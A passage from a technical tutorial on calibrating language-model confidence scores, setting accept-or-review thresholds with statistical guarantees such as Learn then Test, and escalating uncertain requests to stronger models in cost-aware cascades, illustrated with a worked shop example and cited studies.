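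Neither step improved calibration much. Together they lowered ECE on the bank questions from 0.251 to 0.223, and fitting a temperature to labelled examples then lowered it to 0.088. On another benchmark, temperature scaling reduced ECE for seven of eight models but raised it from 0.270 to 0.301 for the eighth, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

Rotating a list of nine actions takes nine calls per request, but AnyJev can stop early when one option has a large enough lead. In a test with 18 options, it used 7.3 rotations on average and reached the same decision as the full 18 rotations in 98.7% of cases.

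### Collecting labels and testing the correction

The calibration set should be a random sample of the requests the wrapper will handle. Shops often have labels only for the cases employees reviewed, mostly low-confidence ones. Those labels contain little information about the answers the wrapper accepts, so employees also need to check a sample of the accepted answers. They should check them without seeing the model's confidence, which might influence their judgement. Rare but costly types of request may need extra labels.

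Labelling mistakes distort the correction. If employees mark right answers as wrong, the corrected confidence will be too low. Khan and Misri recommend having a second person label a sample independently, then checking whether the correction changes when the cases with conflicting labels are left out.

A correction looks better on the cases used to fit it than on new ones. Binning always has an ECE of zero on its own calibration set, even with only three requests per group, because it sets each group's confidence equal to that group's accuracy. If labels are too scarce for a separate test set, the developer can use cross-fitting. This divides the cases into five parts, fits the correction to four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats until every part has been the test set. Related cases should stay in the same part. For example, Nandakishore's data had five questions about each business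 case, so the study never split the questions about one case between fitting and testing.

Random splits can still underestimate calibration error, because the test cases closely resemble the fitting cases. With a separate temperature for each group, Khan and Misri measured an average ECE of 0.073 on one random split but 0.099 when they held out whole datasets in turn. A shop can run a similar check by testing on requests from a later month, which may also show whether calibration is getting worse over time.

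Cases from the model's own training data are unsuitable for fitting a calibration method, because the model does unusually well on them. When Nandakishore fitted temperatures to such cases, expected calibration error (ECE) on new cases was 0.087, compared with 0.024 for temperatures fitted to cases the model had not seen.

Choosing the threshold on the same cases used to fit the correction also makes the error rate look lower than it will be on new decisions. Nandakishore did this with isotonic regression, aiming for at most 10% errors among accepted answers. The error rate was 9.2% on the fitting data but 14.0% on new decisions. With enough labelled cases, a developer can avoid this by fitting the correction on one part of the data, choosing the threshold on a second and measuring the error rate on a third.

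## Setting the threshold and the safety margin

A developer can set the threshold by weighing the harm of a wrong action against the effort of a review, which requires calibrated confidence. Alternatively, the developer can guarantee a minimum accuracy among accepted answers and find the lowest threshold that meets it, which requires enough labelled cases to support the guarantee.

### The break-even threshold

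Suppose a wrong action costs the shop $6, while a review by an employee costs $1 and always leads to the right action. If an answer has probability p of being right, acting on it costs 6 × (1 − p) dollars on average. A review costs $1 whatever p is. Acting is therefore cheaper when 1 − p is below 1/6, which means that p is above 0.833. In general,

break-even threshold = 1 − (cost of a review / cost of a wrong action)

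Under Chow's rule, the model acts only if its confidence is at least 1 − t, where t is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a wrong action. If a wrong action costs as much as two reviews, the threshold is 0.50. If it costs as much as 100 reviews, the threshold is 0.99.

The table shows what each possible threshold on the assistant's stated confidence would cost the shop over its 1,000 requests.

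| Threshold on stated confidence | Accepted | Errors | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 0 | 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 40 | $240 | $500 | $740 |
| 0.85 | 700 | 80 | $480 | $300 | $780 |
| 0.75 | 850 | 125 | $750 | $150 | $900 |
| 0.65 | 950 | 170 | $1,020 | $50 | $1,070 |
| 0.55 (accept everything) | 1,000 | 200 | $1,200 | $0 | $1,200 |

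If the wrapper compares raw confidence with the 0.833 threshold, it accepts the requests at 0.95 and 0.85, and the total cost is $780. Correction lowers the 0.85 to 0.80, which is below the threshold, so the wrapper accepts only the 0.95 group and the total cost falls to $740. The $40 difference comes from the 200 requests in the 0.85 group. Acting on them causes 40 errors, which cost $240, while reviewing them costs $200.

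Miscalibration does more harm when errors are expensive. If a wrong action cost $15, the threshold would be 0.933. The top group's raw confidence would still exceed it, and the total cost would be $1,100, more than the cost of reviewing everything. The group's corrected confidence of 0.92 is below the threshold, so every request would go to an employee.

Brom and Weigang measured the same effect on Portuguese virtual-assistant commands. They counted each review as a loss of 1, so reviewing every command gives an average loss of 1. When a wrong action counted as 10, the multilingual version of Laya had an average loss of 0.99 with its raw probabilities, barely better than reviewing everything, and 0.79 after temperature scaling. When a wrong action counted as 100, temperature scaling reduced the average loss from 3.04 to 1.28, which was still worse than reviewing everything.

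A developer can also skip the formula and pick the threshold with the lowest total cost on labelled cases, as the table above allows. For Jev at a ratio of 10 to 1, the threshold picked this way had a cost of 0.234 per command on new cases, slightly less than the 0.248 for the formula's threshold. At 100 to 1, this method can pick a poor threshold because the lowest total depends on a handful of errors. For a version of Laya fine-tuned on such commands, the threshold picked this way had a cost of 0.90 on new cases, compared with 0.59 for the formula's.

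Some developers instead maximise F1, a standard score that penalises accepted errors and unnecessary reviews almost equally. For Jev, that meant accepting 97.2% of commands, including 39 wrong answers per 1,000 commands. Maximising F1 is a poor choice when a wrong action is much worse than an unnecessary review.

The developer can also use the formula to set a separate threshold for each action. If a wrong status update costs the shop $2 and a wrong refund costs $50, the thresholds are 0.50 and 0.98. The developer needs no more labels for this, provided the confidence is calibrated separately for each action.

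### The safety margin as a statistical bound

The corrected confidence of 0.92 is an estimate from 500 checked requests. It would be less reliable if employees had checked only 50 and found 46 right.

A Beta distribution describes how far the true accuracy may fall below the measured accuracy. If the developer treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally plausible before seeing any labels, then after c right answers out of n, the true accuracy follows a Beta distribution with parameters c + 1 and n − c + 1. The 5% quantile of this distribution is a lower bound that the true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability, which statisticians call the bound's credibility.

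The lower bound on accuracy is about 0.897 for 460 right out of 500, and about 0.829 for 46 out of 50, just under the break-even threshold of 0.833. A wrapper that requires the lower bound to reach break-even would accept the first group and send the second to review. The lower bound is 0.023 below the observed accuracy with 500 labels and 0.091 below it with 50, so a fixed safety margin of 0.05 would be stricter than necessary with 500 labels and too lenient with 50.

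A safety margin raises average cost. A shop that cares only about that average should compare its best estimate of accuracy with the break-even threshold, because overestimates and underestimates balance out over many decisions. With 46 right out of 50, acting still has the lower expected cost. The margin protects the shop when a group is less accurate than it looked. It is most useful when the developer has tried several thresholds and kept the one that looked best, or when the shop has promised a particular accuracy.

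### Three rules for keeping a promise

Many organisations can't estimate what an error would cost them, but can say how many errors they would tolerate. A manager might require at least 90% of the accepted answers to be right. Some papers express this requirement as a risk budget, which here allows up to 10% of accepted answers to be wrong. The developer wants the lowest threshold that meets the requirement, because it leaves the fewest requests to review.

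In the simplest method, the point rule, the developer tries each threshold on the labelled cases, starting with the lowest, and keeps the first whose accepted answers are at least 90% right. For the assistant, that threshold is 0.95, where 460 of the 500 accepted answers are right. When there are many possible thresholds, the search tends to stop where the measured accuracy only just reaches the target. The true accuracy there is about as likely to be below the target as above it, so Brom and Weigang expected the point rule to fail about half the time.

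The Beta rule searches in the same way but requires the lower bound, instead of the measured accuracy, to reach the target. The assistant got 460 of 500 accepted answers right, but the lower bound is 0.897, which misses a 90% target. If employees checked 1,000 accepted answers and found 920 right, the measured accuracy would still be 92%, but the lower bound would rise to about 0.904, which is enough.

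*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a threshold as a series of statistical tests. Each test assumes that the threshold falls short of the promised accuracy, then calculates how likely results at least as good as those on the labelled cases would be. If the promise is 90% and the true accuracy is exactly that, a sample of 500 accepted answers would contain 460 or more correct ones about 7.5% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. The probability of 920 or more out of 1,000 is 1.8%, so the threshold passes.

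The version that suits a wrapper has five steps:

1. Before looking at the labels, fix the target accuracy, the permitted chance of failure (δ, often 0.05) and a list of thresholds.
2. Start with the highest threshold that accepts enough cases to have any chance of passing.
3. Count the accepted cases, n, and the right answers among them, c. Calculate the probability of c or more right answers out of n if the accuracy were exactly the target.
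4. If that probability is at most δ, the threshold passes. Move to the next lower one and repeat, stopping at the first failure.
5. Use the lowest threshold that passed. If none did, accept nothing.

The fixed order matters because testing many thresholds gives bad ones many chances to pass by luck. In a fixed sequence, a bad threshold can pass only if the first bad one does, which has probability at most δ.

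Another option is to divide δ among the tests. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, tests 100 thresholds with an allowance of 0.0005 each. This method requires no fixed order, but each threshold needs much stronger evidence to pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that using a fixed order let them certify considerably more.

With δ at 0.05, at most 5% of calibration samples would lead to a threshold that breaks the promise. This guarantee assumes that the calibration cases are a random sample of the requests the wrapper will handle, and that the list of thresholds doesn't depend on them. Developers often take the list from the calibration scores, which makes the guarantee approximate. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) describes an exact alternative that builds the list from one part of the labelled data and runs the tests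 on another.

The table shows all three rules applied to the assistant's 1,000 requests with a lower promise of 85%. The last column gives the probability from step 3.

| Threshold | Right / accepted | Measured accuracy | Beta lower bound | Learn then Test probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 460 / 500 | 0.920 | 0.897 | below 0.001 |
| 0.85 | 620 / 700 | 0.886 | 0.864 | 0.004 |
| 0.75 | 725 / 850 | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.43 |

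The point rule chooses 0.75, where the measured accuracy is barely above the target. The other two choose 0.85 and accept 150 fewer requests.

All three rules only count right answers above each threshold, so they work on raw confidence as well as on corrected confidence.

A promise applies to the average accuracy of all accepted answers, so meeting it can still mean accepting some answers that lose money. The threshold of 0.85 meets the 85% promise because the top group's higher accuracy offsets the 200 requests at that level, which are only 80% right. At $6 per error, those 200 requests should go to review. A shop that knows its costs should therefore start from the break-even threshold and treat any promise as an additional condition.

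The average can also hide a bad group, such as the refund disputes among the assistant's most confident answers. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, found a similar problem in a detector of AI-generated images. At a single certified threshold, the detector missed 0–2% of fakes from the two easiest image generators and 23–30% from two of the hardest.

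### How many labels a promise needs

Even a perfect record supports a promise only if it is long enough. If all n accepted answers are right, the Beta lower bound at 95% credibility is 0.05^(1/(n + 1)). For this to reach a target α, n has to be at least

ln 0.05 / ln α − 1

rounded up. A 95% promise needs 58 accepted answers without an error, a 99% promise needs 298 and a 99.5% promise needs 597. Learn then Test needs one more in each case when δ is 0.05.

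Errors quickly raise the minimum number of accepted answers. For a 95% promise, the Beta rule needs 92 accepted answers if one is wrong and 123 if two are. The minimum is largest when the model's accuracy is only slightly above the promised level. An assistant that gets 92% of its answers right would need a little over 600 accepted cases to support a 90% promise. These figures count only accepted cases, so a shop that accepts half its requests has to label about twice as many randomly chosen requests.

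The number of labels required also depends on the statistical bound. Zhou and Wang compared the exact binomial bound, which Learn then Test uses here, with Hoeffding's inequality, which is more general. They divided a 10% chance of failure among 200 candidate thresholds. To support a 90% guarantee, the exact bound required 73 accepted cases without an error, while Hoeffding's required 380. For a 95% guarantee, the numbers were 149 and 1,520. There is no reason to use the looser Hoeffding bound when answers are simply right or wrong.

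Separate guarantees for each action also require more calibration data. Brom and Weigang tried separate thresholds for 59 types of command, which left about 17 calibration cases per type. At a target of 99%, the Beta rule accepted no commands. The point rule accepted some, but missed the target in 34% to 85% of the trials.

### How often the rules keep their promises

Brom and Weigang compared the rules in 190 evaluations of Jev and several versions of Laya, covering different languages, subjects and targets. In the main design, they treated 2,000 labelled questions as the whole population. They drew a calibration sample of 1,000 from it, chose a threshold with each rule and checked each threshold against all 2,000. They repeated this up to 10,000 times per evaluation. A rule violated the guarantee if its thresholds fell short of the target in clearly more than 5% of the draws.

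The point rule violated the guarantee in 147 of the 190 evaluations, while Learn then Test never did. The Beta rule violated it once, with a failure rate of 5.5%, and six other cases were too close to the limit to judge. The table gives some of the results for virtual-assistant commands. Each cell shows how often the chosen threshold fell short, followed by the average number of commands accepted per 1,000.

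| Model, language and promise | Point rule | Beta rule | Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese, 99% | 38.6%, 848 | 1.4%, 400 | 1.4%, 338 |
| Fine-tuned multilingual Laya, Portuguese, 99% | 40.8%, 953 | 2.0%, 879 | 1.9%, 851 |
| Laya typed-decisions, English, 99% | 53.4%, 631 | 3.4%, 344 | 1.2%, 214 |
| Jev, Portuguese, 95% | 41.6%, 993 | 2.9%, 975 | 2.9%, 974 |

The reduction in accepted commands needed for a reliable guarantee varies widely. For Jev at 95%, Learn then Test accepted 19 fewer commands per 1,000 than the point rule. At 99%, it accepted 338 instead of 848. Much of that reduction comes from Jev's rounding, because a threshold has to accept all the answers at 1.00 or none of them, and their accuracy was too close to the target for a sample of 1,000 to show reliably whether they met it. In a related test, the Beta rule found no acceptable threshold for Jev in more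 than half of the trials. The averages in the table therefore combine samples in which the wrapper accepted most commands with samples in which it accepted none.

The extra reviews are worthwhile only if they cost less than the errors they prevent. The Beta rule required about 14 more reviews than the point rule for each error avoided with the fine-tuned Laya, and between 78 and 92 more with Jev. An error in the shop costs as much as six reviews, so a 99% promise would waste money with either model. Such a promise would make sense for actions that are dangerous or hard to reverse.

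On average, the Beta rule accepted more cases than Learn then Test in 128 of the evaluations and fewer in none. This is mostly because Learn then Test stops at the first threshold that fails, while the Beta rule checks every threshold and takes the lowest that qualifies, even if higher ones failed. That threshold can qualify by chance in the calibration data, so the method has no formal guarantee. Developers can check for this problem by running the Beta rule on their own data twice, once searching every threshold and once stopping at the first failure. If the full search accepts far more cases, they should distrust the extra coverage. In the three sets of trials where this happened, the promise failed in 17% to 98% of the affected draws.

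Zhou and Wang reached a similar conclusion about the point rule in simulations with 200 calibration cases. When they set a 5% error limit, the error rate at the chosen threshold exceeded it in 49% to 73% of trials.

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) studies decisions for which no employee is available. (System One is TypeSafe's name for typed decision models.) The software decides whether to allow a message, or whether to discard a document. When the model is unsure, the software takes the cautious action, which is to block the message or keep the document. The risk is the share of allowed messages that it should have blocked, or of discarded documents that it should have kept.

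They tested 47 model-dataset pairs at six risk budgets from 5% to 50%. The naive rule applied the risk budget directly to the model's probabilities, so with a 15% budget it allowed any message with a predicted probability of harm below 15%. The empirical rule was a form of the point rule. They ran Learn then Test with δ set to 0.10.

| Rule | Settings with a measurable risk | Exceeded the budget | Average excess (percentage points) | Largest excess |
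|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 42.0% | 7.09 | 73.26 |
| Empirical | 209 | 51.7% | 1.17 | 8.57 |
| Learn then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.10 | 3.47 |

The empirical rule exceeded the budget more often than the naive rule, but by much less. Even an unreliable search through labelled cases therefore prevented the worst failures, which came from trusting badly calibrated probabilities. In one such failure, the model Span-01 had a 15% budget, but 60.9% of the messages it allowed were harmful.

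Learn then Test is sometimes less strict than the naive rule. On one moderation dataset, with Jev's probabilities and the same 15% budget, the naive rule allowed 68.7% of the harmless messages at a risk of 3.3%, while Learn then Test allowed 96.8% at a risk of 12.8%. Judging by the labels, the naive threshold was too cautious and sent messages to review that didn't need it, which in the shop example would waste $1 per review.

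### When no threshold qualifies

Strict budgets often left Messoudi and Mansar without a usable threshold. Learn then Test certified one for only 10 of the 47 pairings at a 5% budget, and for 36 at a 50% budget. Without a certified threshold, the software would have had to block every message or keep every document.

Sometimes a rule finds no threshold because there are too few labels, which the developer can fix by collecting more. With 250 calibration cases and a target of 99%, neither the Beta rule nor Learn then Test found a threshold for any of the models that Brom and Weigang tested. The point rule still produced thresholds, but they missed the target in 50% to 65% of the trials.

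In other cases, the confidence score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. Zhou and Wang tested detectors of unusual machine sounds with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.65. At budgets up to 20%, the rules with guarantees accepted almost nothing. A better model helps. When Messoudi and Mansar trained Kev, a small open-weight typed model, on about 10,000 examples from tasks like these, the number of settings with a certified threshold rose from 13 to 31 out of 36.

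A third possibility is that the input doesn't contain enough information. Chow's m(x) is the probability of the most likely option given everything in the input x. Brom and Weigang proved that accuracy on the accepted cases can't exceed the average of m(x) over those cases, whatever the model or threshold. Suppose customers with two open orders who write "cancel it" mean the newer one 60% of the time. If nothing else in the request shows which order they mean, no model can be right about more than 60% of these requests. Raising the threshold can exclude these requests without making the answers to them more accurate.

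Brom and Weigang may have reached such a limit with LIAR2, a set of political claims that fact-checkers had rated on a six-level scale of truthfulness. The models received only the claim. No rule, not even the point rule, accepted any case at a target of 90% or 95%. Among the 20 most confident answers, Jev got 45% right, and versions of Laya fine-tuned for the task got 60% to 65% right. No one can observe the limit itself, so a better model might have done somewhat better.

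Averaging the probabilities from Jev and the fine-tuned models raised accuracy on the 100 most confident answers to 67%, compared with 50% and 60% for the models alone. Adding the speaker's record of earlier ratings produced no detectable improvement. It worked much better to ask the models an easier question, which half of the scale a claim belonged to. Then 95% to 97% of the 100 most confident answers were right, so 90% accuracy could be promised for about a tenth of the claims.

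The shop could do the same with its cancellation requests. The assistant may be unable to identify which order the customer means, but it can probably recognize that the customer wants to cancel something. It could then open the cancellation page and let the customer pick the order.

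## Deciding whether to escalate to a stronger model

So far, the wrapper could either act on the assistant's answer to a request or send the case to an employee. Many systems can also ask a stronger model, which usually costs more than the first model but less than a person. Escalating helps only if the stronger model gets the request right, so the developer has to estimate how likely that is, as well as how likely the assistant is to be wrong.

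### The escalation inequality

Let p be the probability that the assistant's answer is right and q the probability that the stronger model's answer would be. If a wrong action costs L and the extra call costs c, accepting the assistant's answer costs (1 − p) × L on average, and escalating costs c + (1 − q) × L. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

(q − p) × L > c

Suppose the stronger model costs the shop $0.30 per call. A wrong action costs $6, so to justify its price, the stronger model has to be at least 5 percentage points more accurate than the assistant on the requests it receives. The table shows the stronger model's accuracy on the same 1,000 requests, again with invented numbers, and the average cost per request of each choice. These averages exclude the assistant's own calls, which cost the same in every case.

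| Stated confidence | Requests | Assistant right | Stronger model right | Accept | Escalate | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 92% | 94% | $0.48 | $0.66 | $1.00 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 80% | 90% | $1.20 | $0.90 | $1.00 |
| 0.75 | 150 | 70% | 85% | $1.80 | $1.20 | $1.00 |
| 0.65 | 100 | 55% | 70% | $2.70 | $2.10 | $1.00 |
| 0.55 | 50 | 40% | 42% | $3.60 | $3.78 | $1.00 |

The stronger model adds little at either end of the confidence range. At 0.95 confidence the assistant is right on most requests, and at 0.55 both models are usually wrong. Escalating a request from the lowest confidence band costs $0.30 and prevents $0.12 of errors, yet a wrapper that escalates based only on confidence would escalate those requests first.

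Without employees to review cases, the shop should escalate the three middle bands and accept the other two, at a total cost of $990. With employees available, the cheapest policy accepts the top band ($240), escalates the 0.85 band ($180) and sends the other 300 requests to employees ($300). The total is $720, compared with $740 for the best policy without the stronger model.

That $20 saving is uncertain. Escalating beats sending the request to an employee only if the stronger model is right more than 88.3% of the time. An accuracy of 90% on 200 requests has a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 94%, so the true accuracy could be below that threshold. The shop would need more labeled requests from that band to be sure.

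### When both models fail on the same requests

A stronger model can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In the 0.85 band, the 20 extra right answers might come from correcting 28 of the assistant's 40 errors but getting 8 answers wrong that the assistant had right. *Signed Rescue Routing* (2026) treats the value of escalation as a quantity that can be negative. It points out that escalating whenever the small model is probably wrong is the correct rule only if the large model never makes mistakes. A better estimate of the small model's errors doesn't solve this, because it contains no information about what the large model can do.

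Questions that are hard for one model are often hard for others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared probability forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Surprising outcomes create some correlation by increasing every forecaster's error, but this applies to people too.

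When two models are both wrong, they also tend to give the same wrong answer. On multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more of this agreement between models from the same developer and between models of similar size. More accurate models also agreed more when wrong, so upgrading both models in a cascade may make matching errors more common. If the wrapper treats disagreement between the two models as a warning, it will miss these errors. Without that check, it makes no difference whether the wrong answers match, since the shop pays $6 either way.

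*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of typed decision models, reports an extreme case of shared errors from a test in which models graded other models' answers. On Jev's most confident mistakes, about 96% of the verdicts from ordinary language models repeated the error, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. A cascade would accept such confident answers without escalating them, so the finding mainly shows that raising the confidence threshold to catch them would help very little.

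Overlapping errors between models limit the gain in accuracy more than the saving in cost. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), cascades matched the best language-model judge for less than half its cost on seven of nine sets of grading tasks. Even with the more capable group of judges, the best cascade was only 3.7 points more accurate than the best single judge.

A developer can measure how much the two models' errors overlap by running both on a few hundred labelled requests. The survey suggests that a cascade won't help if the first model is right less than 60% of the time, and will help little if more than 80% of the errors overlap. These cut-offs are rough, and the inequality above is a better guide for a developer who knows the costs.

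The developer can also train the wrapper to predict the benefit directly. In *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, a small auxiliary model uses the question to predict how confident the large model would be, without running it. A classifier combines this prediction with option probabilities from several layers inside the small model, then estimates the chance that the small model is wrong and the large one right. With LLaMA-2 models of 13 and 70 billion parameters, this cut escalations by up to 42.5%. However, the training target gives the same label to requests where escalation would replace a correct answer with a wrong one and requests where it would not affect correctness.

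### How many models a cascade needs

Cascades are older than language models. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) traces them to the object detectors that Viola and Jones built in 2001, which used fast tests to discard most of an image before running slower ones. FrugalGPT (2023) applied the idea to commercial language models, querying them in order of cost until a trained scorer rated an answer good enough. In AutoMix (2024), the small model checked its own answer several times, and a decision rule used the results to determine whether to call a larger one.

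FrugalGPT's experiments used three models in sequence and did not test whether the best two would have done as well. Bouchard tested this with eight models, from Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o and MiniMax-M2.7, and five benchmarks covering exam questions, trivia, obscure facts, mathematics and programming. The study used nine scores to decide when to escalate. Five came directly from token probabilities, two from small predictors trained to recognise right answers, and two from predictors trained to estimate how much the next model would improve on the current one. For each of 500 budgets, the study used a search on half the questions to choose the models and thresholds, then measured the result on the other half.

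Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing three, four or five models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and added at most 0.43 points in the other 17. The search often chose longer cascades because they scored higher on the questions used to choose them, but they did no better on new questions. Overfitting only partly explains why longer cascades didn't help, since a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget even when Bouchard chose and tested each cascade on the same questions.

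Training a score to predict improvement helped somewhat. In 8 of 10 comparisons on two-model cascades, it gave a larger gain than training on the same inputs to predict correctness, though in one of those 8 the difference was only 0.01 points. A plain token-probability score was still the best of the nine scores on the exam questions and the obscure facts.

There is little reason to start with more than two models. But these results average over many budgets and come from one pool of models, so a third might still help a developer with a particular budget.

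### Why shared difficulty removes the gain

Bouchard also derived an identity that explains when a confidence score is useful for escalation. Suppose a wrapper escalates some share of requests, starting with the least confident. Compare its accuracy with what it would get by escalating the same share at random, and average the difference over every share from 0 to 1. With two models,

average gain over random escalation = a₁(1 − a₁)(A₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(A₂ − ½)

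Here a₁ is the first model's accuracy and a₂ is the stronger model's, both over all requests. A₁ is the AUROC of the first model's confidence for predicting whether the first model is correct, and A₂ is the AUROC of that same confidence for predicting whether the stronger model is correct.

The A₁ term is larger when low confidence picks out the first model's errors. The formula subtracts the A₂ term because low confidence may also pick out requests that the stronger model would get wrong, and escalating those wastes the extra call.

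In the shop, a₁ is 0.80 and A₁ is 0.741. The stronger model's accuracy over all five bands is 0.869, and A₂ is 0.732. The average gain is 0.0386 − 0.0265, or about 1.2 percentage points. If the assistant's confidence were unrelated to the stronger model's correctness, A₂ would be 0.5 and the gain would be 3.9 points. The assistant's confidence ranks the stronger model's answers almost as well as the assistant's own, because it mostly reflects how hard the request is.

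Bouchard confirmed the effect with simulated scores. Each predicted its own model's correctness with an AUROC of 0.9, compared with 0.63 to 0.80 for the real scores. When the scores reflected only that model's correctness, allowing a third model added 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. Bouchard then made the scores also reflect each question's difficulty, measured by how many of the other seven models got it wrong, while keeping the AUROC at 0.9. When the scores reflected difficulty as much as possible, the third model no longer helped on any of those four benchmarks.

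On the trivia questions, this change raised A₂ from 0.71 to 0.91 and cut the gain over random escalation from 5.7 to 2.0 points. On mathematics, A₂ reached 0.93 and the gain became −1.1 points, so escalating requests at random would have been better. A developer comparing two confidence scores for escalation therefore shouldn't choose by AUROC alone.

### A cascade on production data

Kotte (2026), in *UCCI*, tested a cascade on 75,000 labelled searches from a photo-management product. The model turns each search into structured data, with up to six details such as the camera, lens and aperture. A model with 4 billion parameters answers first, and one with 12 billion handles the escalated searches. The uncertainty score u is 1 minus the average top-two margin over the T tokens of the answer:

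u = 1 − (1/T) Σ (pₜ,₁ − pₜ,₂)

Here pₜ,₁ and pₜ,₂ are the probabilities of the best and second-best tokens at position t. Kotte used isotonic regression on 22,500 searches to convert u into the probability that the answer contained an error. Kotte then ran both models on another 15,000 searches and chose the threshold that met an accuracy target at the lowest cost. Kotte used the remaining 37,500 for testing.

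The small model scored 0.847 on F1, which here penalises both wrong and missing details. The large model scored 0.932 but took about three times as long. At a target of 0.91, the cascade's average cost was 2.08, with the small model's cost set to 1 and the large model's to 3.02. Kotte reports this as a 31% saving over using the large model for everything.

The true saving is probably smaller, because Kotte's formula counts only the large model's cost for an escalated search, even though the small model has to answer first to produce the score. The published costs imply that the cascade escalated about 53.5% of searches. The average cost with both models included is 1 + 0.535 × 3.02, or about 2.6, so the saving is nearer 13%. If the large model costs r times as much as the small one, a cascade saves money only if it escalates less than 1 − 1/r of the requests. That limit is 67% for these two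 models and 90% when the large model costs ten times as much.

Kotte also proves that a threshold is the cheapest rule that uses only u, given three assumptions:

- The large model costs more than the small one.
- The error probabilities are calibrated.
- The large model is equally accurate whichever requests the wrapper escalates.

The assumption of equal accuracy is the easiest to violate. It nearly held for the photo searches, where the large model scored 0.928 on escalated searches and 0.932 overall. It fails badly in the shop, where the stronger model's accuracy falls from 94% in the top band to 42% in the bottom band.

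Kotte credits calibration with most of the benefit. Calibration reduced ECE from 0.12 to 0.03 on the same data Kotte used to fit it. However, isotonic regression doesn't reverse the order of any two searches, so a well-chosen threshold on the raw score would escalate almost the same searches. Using entropy instead of the margin raised the cost from 2.08 to 2.31, probably because the margin is a better signal for this task.

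The savings can be larger when the models are closer in accuracy. In *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, a 2-billion-parameter model screened text for harmful content and passed its uncertain cases to an 8-billion-parameter model. Together they came within a percentage point of the larger model's accuracy, at 55% lower cost.

### Choosing the two models

Rafe and Das express a cascade's accuracy as

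cascade accuracy = a₁ + e × d

where e is the share of requests the cascade escalates and d is the stronger model's accuracy minus the first model's on those requests. The cascade is more accurate than the first model alone only if d is positive. It can be more accurate than the stronger model alone only if the first model does better on the requests it keeps. In the shop, the stronger model is more accurate even in the top band, so no threshold could make the cascade more accurate than the stronger model. It can only make it cheaper.

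Rafe and Das tested pairs of models on two benchmarks, one with 150 kinds of request to a virtual assistant and the other with business decisions such as whether to pay an invoice. They chose each threshold for accuracy, using data separate from the test questions. The last column gives the cascade's cost relative to using the second model for everything.

| First model → second model | Benchmark | First alone | Second alone | Cascade | Escalated | Relative cost |
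|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This-that-model → Jev | Assistant requests | 0.863 | 0.913 | 0.927 | 25% | 0.43 |
| This-that-model → Gemma-4-31B | Assistant requests | 0.863 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 30% | 0.37 |
| Kev-9B → Jev | Assistant requests | 0.850 | 0.913 | 0.910 | 56% | 1.08 |
| Jev → Gemma-4-31B | Business decisions | 0.732 | 0.741 | 0.749 | 39% | 0.52 |
| Nimble-9B → Jev | Business decisions | 0.685 | 0.732 | 0.732 | 86% | 7.55 |

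This-that-model and Nimble, like Kev, are open-weight typed decision models. This-that-model was the best first stage on the assistant requests because it is cheap to run and derives from a model trained on that benchmark. Its confidence was good enough that the cascade escalated at most 30% of the requests. Kev-9B was nearly as accurate, but the cascade escalated more than half of the requests when it went first, which cancelled the saving. Nimble-9B costs several times as much to run as Jev, so it was too expensive to put first.

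None of the accuracy gains in the table is clearly more than chance. The first cascade got only 8 more answers out of 600 right than Jev alone. The cost saving is better supported, although it assumes the shop keeps its graphics processors fully busy.

Rafe and Das recommend starting with the cheapest model that is confident when it is correct, then escalating to whichever model within budget is most accurate on the requests where the first has low confidence. A developer with labelled past requests could train a small classifier for the first stage.

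### Escalating to reasoning

The stronger model can be the same model given more time to reason. *ThinkJev* (Ding, Yang and Liu, 2026) used open-weight Qwen models that can either answer immediately or reason first. A wrapper reads the probabilities of the option letters immediately and accepts the top option if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise the model reasons in writing, and the wrapper reads the probabilities again. The model doesn't have to process the prompt a second time, but this saves little time because reasoning takes much longer. On the smallest model, an immediate answer took under a third of a second, while an answer with reasoning took a median of 30 seconds.

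On 8,359 test questions, Qwen3.5-27B was right 62.2% of the time when it answered at once and 82.7% when it always reasoned. The cascade reached 81.6%, but it escalated 62.4% of the questions. The researchers had set a limit of 50% on escalation before the runs, and all four of their models exceeded it.

The cause was again that reasoning can't fix every wrong answer. The cascade sent nearly all the date-comparison questions to reasoning, which raised accuracy from 35.5% to 99.0%. It also sent 97.8% of the chess puzzles, where accuracy rose only from 40.4% to 45.8%. Over the whole test, reasoning would have corrected 1,971 wrong answers and made 260 right ones wrong. On routine questions like those a shop might ask, it would have corrected 183 and made 99 wrong.

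As a simple alternative to confidence, the researchers asked the model whether it could settle each question at a glance, and escalated the questions with the lowest scores. This score was better than confidence for choosing which questions to escalate on three of the four models, and about as good on the fourth. For Qwen3.5-27B, it was worse than confidence at identifying wrong immediate answers (AUROC 0.705 against 0.803), but it captured 49% of the possible advantage over random escalation, compared with 44% for confidence. Bouchard's identity would lead us to expect this if the score depended less on whether the question stayed hard after reasoning.

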